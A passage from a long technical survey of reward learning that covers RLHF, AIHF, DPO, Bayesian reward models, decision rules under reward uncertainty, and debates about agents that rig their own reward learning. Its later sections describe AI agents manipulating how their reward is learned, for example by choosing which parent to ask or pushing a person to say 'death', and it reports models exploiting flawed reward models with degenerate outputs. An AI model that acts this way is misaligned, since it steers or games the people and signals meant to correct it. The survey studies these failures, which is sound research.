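V(π) − (n/α) KL(f ‖ π)

RLHF maximises

V(π) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

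If the starting policy equals the observed frequencies and λ = n/α, the only difference is the order of the policies in the divergence.

The earlier example had three demonstrations of a and one of b, with b worth 1 more and α equal to 2. The matching KL weight is 4/2 = 2. The probability of a is 64.5% under RLHF and 63.4% under the value-based prior. If b were worth 10 more, these would fall to 2% and 14%. RLHF changes the odds exponentially as the reward difference grows, so a large error in the reward does more damage than it would under the value-based prior.

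The two methods also respond differently to the amount of data. With 100 demonstrations in the same proportions, the value-based prior gave 0.746, but RLHF stays at 0.645 unless the developer raises λ to 50. This is because the starting policy reflects the proportion of demonstrations in which each action occurred, but not the number of demonstrations.

Reversing the divergence most clearly affects actions that nobody demonstrated. The value-based prior can give them some probability, but under RLHF any action with zero probability under π₀ stays at zero, because RLHF multiplies π₀'s probabilities by finite factors.

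Neural networks rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a very low probability can be almost as hard to overcome in practice. An answer with a starting probability of one in a billion needs about 20.7λ more reward than a near-certain answer to become equally likely. Training would also have to sample it at least once for its reward to be observed. This makes it harder to learn a good answer that the demonstrations missed, but it also limits the damage when the reward model is unreliable outside its data, as it was for the telephone agent that followed estimated reward alone.

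### Learning one reward from both kinds of data

In RLHF, demonstrations shape the starting policy but have no direct effect on the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, propose using both kinds of data to learn the reward. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), looks for the reward function R that maximises

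w_D × average log π_R(y) + w_P × average log P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | R)

The first average is over demonstrated answers y, and the second is over comparisons in which people preferred y₁ to y₂. The weights w_D and w_P set the balance between them. π_R is the best policy for R under the KL penalty, so it equals π₀ exp(R/λ)/Z. The first term is therefore a Boltzmann likelihood for demonstrations with β = 1/λ, except that exp(R/λ) multiplies π₀ instead of a uniform distribution over answers.

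Training alternates between two steps. First, reinforcement learning improves the policy for the current reward. Then the reward model learns from the comparisons, and it raises the scores of demonstrated answers and lowers the scores of the policy's own answers. If the policy already produces answers like the demonstrations, the changes from the demonstration term cancel out. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this process approaches a stationary point of the objective, which may not be the global maximum.

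Several existing methods are special cases. Setting w_D to zero separates reward learning from policy learning and gives RLHF. Another case comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for π\*:

r(x) = λ log[π\*(x)/π₀(x)] + λ log Z

A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so log Z cancels. The Bradley–Terry likelihood can then use the policy's probabilities in place of rewards. Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) adds a term that favors policies that give high probability to demonstrated answers.

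DPO saves memory and computation, but it no longer requires the policy to be optimal for some reward. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the starting policy gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. People prefer the first answer to the second. RLHF learns to always give the first. A policy that gives the third answer 99% of the time satisfies DPO's objective equally well, although nobody has judged that answer, because the objective only requires the second answer's probability to fall to zero. If the first answer is among the demonstrations, RPO's extra term discourages this, because giving probability to the third answer makes the demonstrations less likely.

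### Does joint learning use the data better?

Li and colleagues argue that RLHF adds two reward estimates, one implicit in the demonstrations and one from the comparisons, regardless of how much data supports each. In their example, two answers are equally good. Demonstrators choose each answer 50 times, and annotators prefer the first in 6 of 10 comparisons. With λ = 1, RLHF gives the first answer a probability of 0.60, because the small set of comparisons determines the whole change from π₀. AIHF pools the counts and gives 56/110, or 0.51. If the demonstrations are instead split 6 to 4 and the comparisons 50 to 50, both methods give the same probabilities as before.

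The two methods also differ when the sources agree. If both sources favour the first answer by 60 to 40, AIHF gives it a probability of 0.60, but RLHF gives it 0.69, and more data would not reduce the difference. Whether the higher figure is an error depends on the aim. A chatbot meant to match how often people choose each answer should stay at 0.60. If people choose the second answer only by mistake, 0.69 is an improvement, and a smaller λ would be better still.

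The experiments support joint learning, although the models are small by current standards. Li and colleagues trained a chatbot with a billion parameters on 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. A separate reward model scored the results, averaged over three runs:

| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
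| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF's lead over RLHF was larger with fewer comparisons, as the argument about unbalanced data predicts.

With a model of 7 billion parameters, AIHF averaged 64.75% on six standard benchmarks, compared with 63.19% for DPO and 59.46% for the starting model. On one of them, grade-school mathematics, it scored 40.56%, below the 44.20% of a self-play variant of AIHF. The hardware could not run standard AIHF at this size, so these results come from a version that replaces its reinforcement learning step with repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own answers.

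They also tested the learned reward itself on RewardBench, where a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher:

| Category | Comparisons only | AIHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Chat Hard | 56.6% | 55.4% |
| Safety | 63.7% | 64.0% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 76.8% |
| Average | 71.2% | 72.6% |

The gain comes entirely from the reasoning category. Over the other three categories, the joint model averaged about half a point less than the model that used only comparisons. Zeng and colleagues report the same figures in their tutorial of October 2026, so the tutorial is not a second test.

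In simulated robot tasks, the demonstrations were better than anything in the comparison data. AIHF outperformed RLHF even though AIHF started from a random policy and RLHF started from one that imitated the demonstrations. RLHF learned its reward only from mediocre behaviour, so the reward did little to help it improve on that starting point.

### Weights that Bayes' rule would set

Like *MAVRL*, AIHF averages the log-likelihoods within each kind of data. In their theoretical analysis, Li and colleagues recover the product rule by multiplying each average by its number of examples. In the experiments, they tune the balance between the kinds of data.

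There were 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the product rule would give the demonstration average 3.4 times the weight of the comparison average. Tests of the DPO-style version used demonstration weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The smallest worked best, with an average benchmark score of 64.3%, compared with 63.5% for the largest. The product rule's weight is about 34,000 times as large as the weight that worked best.

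One reason may be that the starting model had already learned from the same collection of demonstrations. Including them in the likelihood at full weight would count them twice, once in π₀ and once as new evidence. Errors in the model of the demonstrator could also add up, because an answer's log-probability sums over all its tokens, whereas a comparison contributes a single choice. A third possible reason is that Li and colleagues compared the weights by benchmark scores, and the weight with the best scores may not give the most accurate posterior. A tuned weight can compensate for all three, but the result is no longer a posterior from the stated likelihoods.

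### Reward models with uncertainty

RLHF and AIHF both produce a single reward estimate. A Bayesian reward model keeps a distribution over rewards, which helps identify answers whose high score has little support.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) give an example of such an answer in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They trained a language model for too long on an imperfect reward model, then asked it to name a company that gives back to its community. It produced a string of repeated phrases about quality, integrity and compliance. The reward model scored this answer at 7.1, but a larger model that stood in for human judgement scored it at −0.9.

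Their method uses a Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable parameters and fits a normal distribution around them based on how sharply the log posterior curves at its peak. For example, a reward model might have a single weight θ for politeness, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. If people choose the answer that is one unit more polite in 8 of 10 comparisons, the most probable θ is 0.90. The curvature there is 3.06 in absolute value, so the variance is 1/3.06 and the standard deviation is 0.57.

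Suppose we add a second weight, for repetition, with the same prior, and the answers in every comparison were equally repetitive. The comparisons then provide no evidence about this weight, so its standard deviation is still 1. The reward for an answer with ten units more repetition than usual therefore has a standard deviation of at least 10, and this greater uncertainty is how the method can detect answers unlike those in its data.

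Yang and colleagues lowered each answer's score in proportion to the score's uncertainty, measured by either the standard deviation or the variance. They tested this with best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Increasing n leads to answers with higher scores, but also makes it more likely that the chosen answer scores well because of an error in the reward model.

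The experiment used up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. With an ordinary reward model, the score from the larger model eventually fell as the number of answers grew. Penalising uncertainty reduced this decline, and the two kinds of penalty performed about equally well. Averaging several ordinary reward models also worked much better than using one, although earlier research had found that such models can share errors. The evidence is limited because the experiment used a 70-million-parameter reward model and a simulated judge.

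Later methods reduce computation by applying the approximation to only the last layer of the reward model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this for a layer of about 512 parameters and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to request, much as DemPref did for robots. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior from a few demonstrations supplied while the reward model is in use, so a developer can adapt the reward without retraining.

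### Auditing a trained model

A posterior over rewards can also help identify what a trained model is optimising. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover this reward from the models' behaviour.

For each prompt, they collected one continuation from the trained model and one from the original, and treated the trained model's as preferred. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal representation of the text, with a normal prior centred on zero for the weights, and fixed β in the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

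No one judged these pairs. The method counts the trained model's text as better even when neither continuation is toxic, as may happen after a harmless prompt. The inferred reward could therefore include any consistent difference between the two models, such as a change in style. It ranked the trained model's text higher in 75% of pairs for a model with a billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. In a second test, on helpfulness, both figures were about 73%.

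Bou and colleagues also added irrelevant keywords to some prompts to test whether the auditor would detect them. They measured the probability that a marked output would receive a higher warning score than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. Using the variance of the inferred reward as the warning score gave 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier.

This variance rose almost exactly in line with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Bou and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model recognises when its reward estimate is unreliable. But for a weighted sum with independent uncertainties, the variance is

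Var[R(x)] = Σᵢ σᵢ² φᵢ(x)²

where φᵢ(x) is the value of feature i and σᵢ² is the variance of its weight. This is itself a kind of squared distance, so a high correlation is partly built in. The keyword test did not include a detector based on distance alone, which might have done as well.

The strongest test retrained the original model on the mean of the inferred reward. When the auditor had processed only the first of five batches of data, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With two or more batches, its text was fluent and on topic, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier. Training used only the mean, so the improvement must have come from a better estimate of the reward and not directly from lower uncertainty.

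Bou and colleagues place more weight on how much the posterior narrows, which they measure by the log determinant of its covariance matrix. This falls as the posterior's volume shrinks. It was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after five rounds, although accuracy was slightly higher for the single round (76.0% against 75.2%). With exact Bayesian inference, splitting the same data into batches would not change the posterior. The gap in log determinant therefore comes from the approximation if both runs used the same data, but partly reflects the extra data if the single round used less.

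The approximation can also make the posterior look much narrower than it is, because it gives each weight an independent normal distribution. Suppose polite wording and apologies always appear together in the data. The comparisons can then be used to estimate the sum of their weights, but not how that sum is divided between them. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data measure the sum with a variance of 1/99, the true posterior variance of each weight is about 0.50, but the independent approximation gives 0.01. An auditor would conclude that both weights were known precisely, and could badly misjudge a text that was polite but contained no apology.

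Keeping the full covariance matrix avoids this error, because the matrix records that one weight must fall if the other rises. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, includes a Bayesian linear method that keeps the full matrix, using a Laplace approximation. For a last layer of 512 parameters, the matrix has about 262,000 entries, which is small compared with the language model.

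## Choosing a policy while the reward is still uncertain

Once the tea robot has combined its evidence, it still has to pick a policy. In the earlier example with three candidate rewards, a demonstration and a comparison left it with probabilities of 0.63, 0.33 and 0.04. Suppose it can follow either of two policies:

| | Speed only | Speed with care | Care only | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
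| Probability | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 | |
| Value of the fast policy | 10 | −20 | −30 | −1.5 |
| Value of the careful policy | 8 | 9 | 5 | 8.2 |

The fast policy is a poor choice, even though it has a 0.63 probability of being the better one. It loses 29 or 35 points if care matters as well as speed, whereas the careful policy loses just 2 if only speed matters.

The best policy for the most probable reward is not always the policy most likely to be best. If the three rewards had probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, "speed only" would still be the most probable, but the careful policy would be better under the other two, which have a combined probability of 0.60.

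### When the mean reward is enough

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot can maximise expected value using only the mean of its posterior over rewards. Two posteriors with the same mean therefore lead to the same choice, even if one is much wider.

This shortcut assumes that the robot knows how its actions affect the world. Suppose a householder avoids the rug, and there are two equally likely explanations. Either crossing it causes a spill half the time and a spill loses 4 points, or crossing it causes a spill a tenth of the time and a spill loses 20. The expected loss from crossing is 2 points in both cases. But a robot that averaged the spill rates and the penalties separately would estimate the expected loss as 0.3 × 12, or 3.6 points.

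The shortcut also assumes that the robot will learn nothing more before it acts. Suppose it can ask a question that reveals the true reward, but loses 0.5 points for asking. It would then choose the better policy in each case, for an expected value of 9.0 after deducting the 0.5 points, compared with 8.2 if it followed the careful policy without asking. A robot that kept only the mean reward would assign no value to asking, because it would have discarded the uncertainty that makes the answer useful. The agent facing the tiger likewise had a reason to listen before opening a door because it was uncertain where the tiger was.

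### Rewards need a common scale

Averaging values across rewards makes sense only if a point means the same thing under each of them, and choice data cannot establish that. If we multiply every value under "speed only" by ten and divide β by ten under that hypothesis, the householder's choices are as probable as before, so the posterior is unchanged. But the fast policy now has an expected value of 55.2 and the careful policy 53.6, so the robot switches to the fast one.

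When the reward is a weighted sum of features, one remedy is to fix the overall size of the weights. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* rescales each sampled list of weights to length 1. The result depends on how the designer measures the features, since recording distance in centimetres instead of metres changes which weights are large.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a normalised regret instead:

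regret(π, R) = [V_R(best) − V_R(π)] / [V_R(best) − V_R(random)]

V_R is a policy's value under reward R, and the regret is again 0 for the best policy and 1 for a random one. Multiplying the reward by ten or adding a constant to every policy's value does not change the regret. However, the designer has still chosen how to compare the hypotheses, because the gap between the best and random policies now counts as 1 under every reward. A hypothesis that the householder hardly cares therefore gets as much weight as one that they care a great deal.

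### Judging a policy by its worst cases

A cautious designer may care less about the average than about what happens if the robot has misjudged the householder. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 10% level is a policy's average value in the worst 10% of cases. For the fast policy, these consist of the 4% chance of −30 and another 6% at −20, which average −24. Suppose there is also a very cautious policy worth 7 under every reward:

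| Policy | Expected value | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | −1.5 | −24 |
| Careful | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Very cautious | 7 | 7 |

A robot that maximises CVaR picks the very cautious policy, giving up 1.2 points of expected value to gain 0.2 in the worst cases.

Value at risk (VaR) is a simpler measure that gives the boundary of the worst cases instead of their average. At the 5% level, the fast policy's VaR is −20, and it would still be −20 if the least likely outcome were worth −30,000.

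CVaR makes the scale problem worse. Adding 50 to the value of every policy under "care only" would not change the householder's choices or which policy has the highest expected value. But "care only" would no longer be among the worst cases. The careful policy's CVaR would rise to 8 while the very cautious policy's stayed at 7, so the robot would switch to the careful policy. Using regret avoids this because the constant cancels.

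### Bayesian REX on Atari games

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* gave an early comparison of these rules in complex tasks, using a method called Bayesian REX. For each of five Atari games, the method received 12 mediocre demonstrations, ranked in pairs, but not the score. A neural network learned 64 features of the game and then stayed fixed while a sampler drew 200,000 sets of weights for these features from the posterior.

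Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop, whereas standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours of training for a single sample. The researchers then trained one agent on the mean reward and another on the most probable reward:

| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | Most probable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 |
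| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 |

Both agents beat the best demonstration in every game. The agent using the mean did far better in Enduro, while the small differences in Beam Rider and Breakout could easily be due to chance. T-REX, an earlier method that finds a single reward, scored 587 in Enduro, so the other agent's low score is not a general failing of single estimates.

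The posterior was also useful for checking policies. The researchers compared partly trained agents with players that did nothing useful:

| Game and policy | Predicted mean | Predicted 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider: best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider: does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout: best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
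| Breakout: never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout: trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, choosing a policy by expected value favours doing nothing, because longer games tended to have higher scores in the data and a player that does nothing survives until the emulator stops the game after almost 100,000 steps. Looking at the 5th percentile instead makes it immediately clear that this policy is a poor choice.

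In Breakout, the same test would reject the best policy. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the posterior still included the possibility that the player should hit only the lower bricks. Adding one ranked game from each of the two unusual policies corrected both predictions, raising the 5th percentile to 289 for the good policy and lowering it to −13.5 for the one that never releases the ball. A policy can therefore have a bad worst case because it is harmful or only because it is unfamiliar, and more evidence can distinguish the two.

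### Q-based variational IRL

Worst cases depend on the tails of the posterior, which are the hardest part to approximate. Bajgar and colleagues studied this with Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), published in August 2026. QVIRL learns a distribution over the action values Q\* and derives the rewards from them. A neural network gives each action value a mean, a spread and a position in an abstract space, and values at nearby positions are correlated. These correlations allow a learner to be very unsure how much two routes are worth but sure that one is better.

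They generated 100 random grid-worlds of 64 squares, each with five demonstrations of five steps. A slow but accurate sampler supplied a reference posterior. They also tested AVRIL, the method from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. On the scale below, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 that of the best policy, both under the true reward:

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average of the worst 10% under the reference posterior |
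|---|---|---|
| Reference sampler, maximising the mean | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| Reference sampler, maximising CVaR | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, maximising the mean | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, maximising CVaR | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, maximising the mean | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, maximising CVaR | 36.7 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | −4.1 |

Caution improved QVIRL's results in the worst cases by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error, and reduced its expected return under the reference posterior from 106.4 to 89.6. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the edges of the posterior less well than its mean.

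AVRIL benefited much more from caution, but its policy was very poor to begin with. Its posterior was badly overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true reward in only 52% of squares, compared with 90% for QVIRL.

The best policy for the true reward did badly in the worst cases because it did not avoid squares the expert had never visited. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the posterior allowed for large penalties on the rest. Entering them was risky given what the robot knew, even though it turned out well under the true reward.

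QVIRL also worked in larger tasks, Lunar Lander and a highway-driving simulation. It reached expert-like performance with fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, and its performance varied less between runs. The other methods caught up by 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in the highway simulation.

QVIRL learned directly from the screen, with 20 demonstrations of each Atari game, and scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method with no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740. QVIRL was much better at assigning probabilities to the expert's actions in games it had not seen, but it did not score higher.

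### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

A robot can also use its posterior to decide whether it is ready to act. Trinh and colleagues have it sample rewards from the posterior, compute its policy's normalised regret under each, and stop asking for demonstrations when

P(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ 0.95

The designer chooses the threshold ε. A finite sample might miss some bad cases, so the robot uses a slightly more pessimistic figure than the sample's 95th percentile.

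Suppose a random policy in the tea example would be worth 0, −10 and −15 under the three rewards. The careful policy's regret is then 0.2, 0 and 0, so it passes a threshold of 0.3. The fast policy fails because its regret is above 1.5 with probability 0.37. In their experiments, Trinh and colleagues tested the best policy for the most probable reward, which in this example is the fast policy. A robot using the same method would ask for more demonstrations even though it already had an acceptable policy.

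They compared the regret rule with two simpler ones in four simulated environments. One stops asking for demonstrations when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy correctly predicts demonstrations the robot has set aside. In the grid-world and driving tasks, the regret rule was almost always right about whether the robot was ready, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the prediction rule. The rule based on an unchanged policy needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the regret rule but was much less accurate, because a policy can stop changing when new demonstrations merely repeat old information.

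Letting the robot choose where to request demonstrations reduced the number of demonstrated states by about 13%. The rule's accuracy stayed above 95% until around 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal.

In a study with 11 people, the regret rule needed demonstrations in 22% of grid-world states, compared with 45% and 64% for the simpler rules. Participants also rated its policies higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

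The 95% is only as reliable as the posterior. In the earlier example of a householder who overestimated the risk of a spill, ten signals gave the wrong reward a probability of 95%. If the hall route then became two moves longer, the robot would pass the test and keep using the hall, even though crossing the rug would be better by one point.

Trinh and colleagues also propose a version that measures percentage improvement over an existing policy. This brings back part of the scale problem. A policy worth 8 is 100% better than one worth 4, but adding 100 to both values cuts the improvement to about 4%.

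### Steering one's own learning

A robot that acts while it is still learning can affect the evidence it receives. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed an agent that chooses its policy to maximise

E[ Σ_R P(R | h) R(h) ]

Here h is the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, R(h) is the total reward for that history, and P(R | h) is the estimate that a fixed learning rule produces from h. The agent therefore evaluates its behavior using its beliefs about the reward at the end of the history.

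Their example is a child who is choosing between banking and medicine, asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is easier, so it is worth 10, while success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother. The child still asks her if doing so loses a point under both rewards, because 9 is more than 1.

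Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the average of its final estimates. A process is uninfluenceable if it only updates beliefs about some fact that the agent cannot change. The child's process can be either, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | Type of process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact |
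| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable, because the average is the same for both parents, but still influenceable, because the parents may disagree |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process, in which its actions cannot change the average estimate of the reward. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the reward when the other colour wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is one half in both cases, so the average estimate does not change. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

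They also trained agents on a small grid where money lay one step north and a stethoscope one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east, and each move cost 0.1. The experiment treated the mother's answer as correct:

| What the parents would say | What the self-scoring agent learned to do | Score by its own estimate | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
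| Both "doctor" | Avoid both parents and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 |

A second agent pursued whatever reward the mother would have stated if it had gone straight to her. It scored 9.9, 0.9 and 5.0. In the first two cases it already knew her answer, so it did not need to visit her.

This counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to pursue the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent would then gain nothing by writing its own note. But the agent has to work out what would have happened, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

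An uninfluenceable process also does not prevent all manipulation. If the correct reward is the number of times the householder smiles, a robot has a reason to produce smiles by any means, even though its beliefs about the reward never change.

### A fixed but unknown reward

Rohin Shah's reply to Armstrong was about assistance games, also called cooperative IRL. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes these as two-player games in which a person and an assistant share a reward function, but the assistant starts out uncertain what that function is. Shah argued that the best policy for such a game cannot rig its own learning, because the reward is fixed from the start and the assistant can only discover it.

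This follows from a basic property of Bayes' rule. Before hearing an answer, a learner expects no net change in its beliefs:

Σ P(answer) × P(R | answer) = P(R)

Suppose the tea robot asks a question to which the householder would answer "careful" with probability 0.2, 0.7 or 0.9 under the three rewards. The robot expects that answer with probability 0.39, and hearing it would lower the probability of "speed only" from 0.63 to 0.32. The opposite answer would raise it to 0.83. Weighted by the chance of each answer, these two results still average 0.63. The robot can therefore choose a question that teaches it more, as DemPref does, but it cannot choose one that it expects to push its beliefs towards an easier reward.

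Bribing the householder would not help either. If the robot knows that a biscuit will make the householder say "fast" regardless of what they want, that answer is equally likely under every reward, so the posterior stays the same.

The child gains from choosing which parent to ask because planning and learning use different information. The child plans knowing that the mother will say "banker", but the learning rule treats her answer as new information. Shah recommends maximising expected reward under the prior, so that the acting part of the system cannot exploit information that the learning part hasn't used.

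Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) that a fixed reward can itself depend on what a person says. For example, an AI could be rewarded for producing cake if the person says "cake" and for producing death if the person says "death". If death is easier to produce, the AI would try to get the person to say "death", without ever violating Bayes' rule. Such rewards are not always absurd, since a surgeon who needs a patient's consent before operating has a reason to persuade the patient.

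Armstrong's other objection is that people do not know their own reward. Suppose someone would refuse heroin if asked now, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. An assistant that assumes this person knows and pursues a fixed reward has to find one that explains both responses. One such reward makes heroin good when the assistant forces it on the person before asking. The assistant could settle on that reward through ordinary Bayesian updating, and its learning and planning would be consistent with each other.

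People often welcome influence on their preferences, so forbidding all of it would be too strict. Someone who dislikes strawberries might come to love them after a friend suggests trying them again. Armstrong argues that a learner needs assumptions to distinguish this from the heroin case, and that Bayes' rule does not supply them.

Shah agreed that updating on the assumption that people are rational would probably be unsafe, and that assistance games barely address changing preferences. The original claim was only that the best policy for an assistance game does not rig learning relative to that game's own prior. Armstrong accepted this for priors over things the AI cannot influence, but warned that some learning processes only appear to meet this condition. For example, a learner that starts at 50–50 between cake and death and updates on whatever the programmer says appears to have a prior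 and an update rule, but it is completely riggable.

The remaining disagreement was partly about emphasis. Shah treated the heroin case as an example of a bad model of people, and such a model could go wrong in many ways other than rigging. Armstrong thought the resulting behaviour can look the same as rigging, so ruling out rigging in the formal sense is only limited reassurance. Charlie Steiner added that in a cooperative game, people who knew what they really wanted would try to convey it to the assistant. Armstrong agreed that such games are slightly safer, because the person can tell the assistant not to give them heroin, but he expected little difference once an AI could predict everything the person would say.

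*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) dropped the assumption that people know their reward. It studied a person who discovers what they like only by trying it, so the assistant has to form beliefs about the person's beliefs. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a co-author recalls that nobody in AI safety really built on the work, and that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models. Theoretical work has continued, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly.

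### Judging actions by the human's beliefs

Both sides of that dispute assume that the AI should pursue a person's values using its own beliefs about what will happen. Abram Demski questioned this in *Policy Alignment* (2018). Let U be the person's values, s a possible outcome and a an action. A value learner and a policy-aligned AI maximise, respectively,

Σ_s P_AI(s | a) U(s)

Σ_s P_H(s | the AI does a when it has evidence e) U(s)

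P_AI stands for the AI's beliefs and P_H for the person's. The second formula describes what the person would want the AI to do in the AI's situation, judged by the person's own expectations.

One motivation is that a person's choices may not be enough to separate their beliefs from their values. The householder who overestimates the risk of a spill on the rug behaves the same as one who judges the risk correctly but minds spills more. A policy-aligned robot does not need to distinguish between them, because both would want it to use the hall.

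Demski gives an example in which using the AI's own beliefs backfires. A predictor puts $1,000 in a box if it expects the AI to take half the money, and $10 if it expects the AI to take everything. The AI starts with a proof of what the predictor will do, so it knows how much is in the box. A value learner takes everything, because half of a known amount is always less, so it gets only $10. A person without that proof expects $500 from an AI that takes half and $10 from one that takes everything, so they would want the AI to take half.

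One commenter objected that a value learner with a good decision theory could also get the $500 if its starting beliefs did not include the proof. Demski replied that it is hard to remove such knowledge without also removing what the AI needs to understand the situation, and that this difficulty is a reason to start from the human's beliefs.

In a simpler example, the AI expects a plan to go well, people expect it to go badly, and there is no time to settle the disagreement. The value learner carries out the plan and the policy-aligned AI does not. The better choice depends on who is right. Suppose again that the hall route becomes two moves longer. The rug route is now worth 7 and the hall route 6, but the householder still thinks the rug route is worth only 4. A policy-aligned robot would use the hall and lose a point because of the householder's mistake.

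Other commenters made the same objection using a lottery. They argued that an AI that knows the winning numbers should surely buy the ticket, even if it cannot explain how it knows them. Demski replies that people would want the AI to buy the ticket if they consider it reliable about lotteries, and otherwise have no reason to want this. A policy-aligned AI can also use any method that the person trusts more than their own judgement. This helps only if people trust the right methods, and Demski acknowledges that they may not.

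Another worry was that the AI would only imitate people and never outperform them. Demski replied that it could still search through far more plans than a person could, as long as it judged them by the person's standards. But a commenter pointed out that if the AI improves on people by explaining its plans until they approve, it is aligning itself with something it can manipulate, which is the steering problem again.

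Human beliefs are also inconsistent, so the AI would still have to decide which of them are mistakes. Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", doubted that an AI should uncritically adopt any part of a confused person's probabilities.

One commenter proposed a compromise in which the AI would pursue the person's values using its own beliefs, but ask for clarification whenever its choice differed too much from the one a policy-aligned AI would make. In the house with the longer hall, the robot would tell the householder how rarely the rug causes a spill and ask before crossing it.
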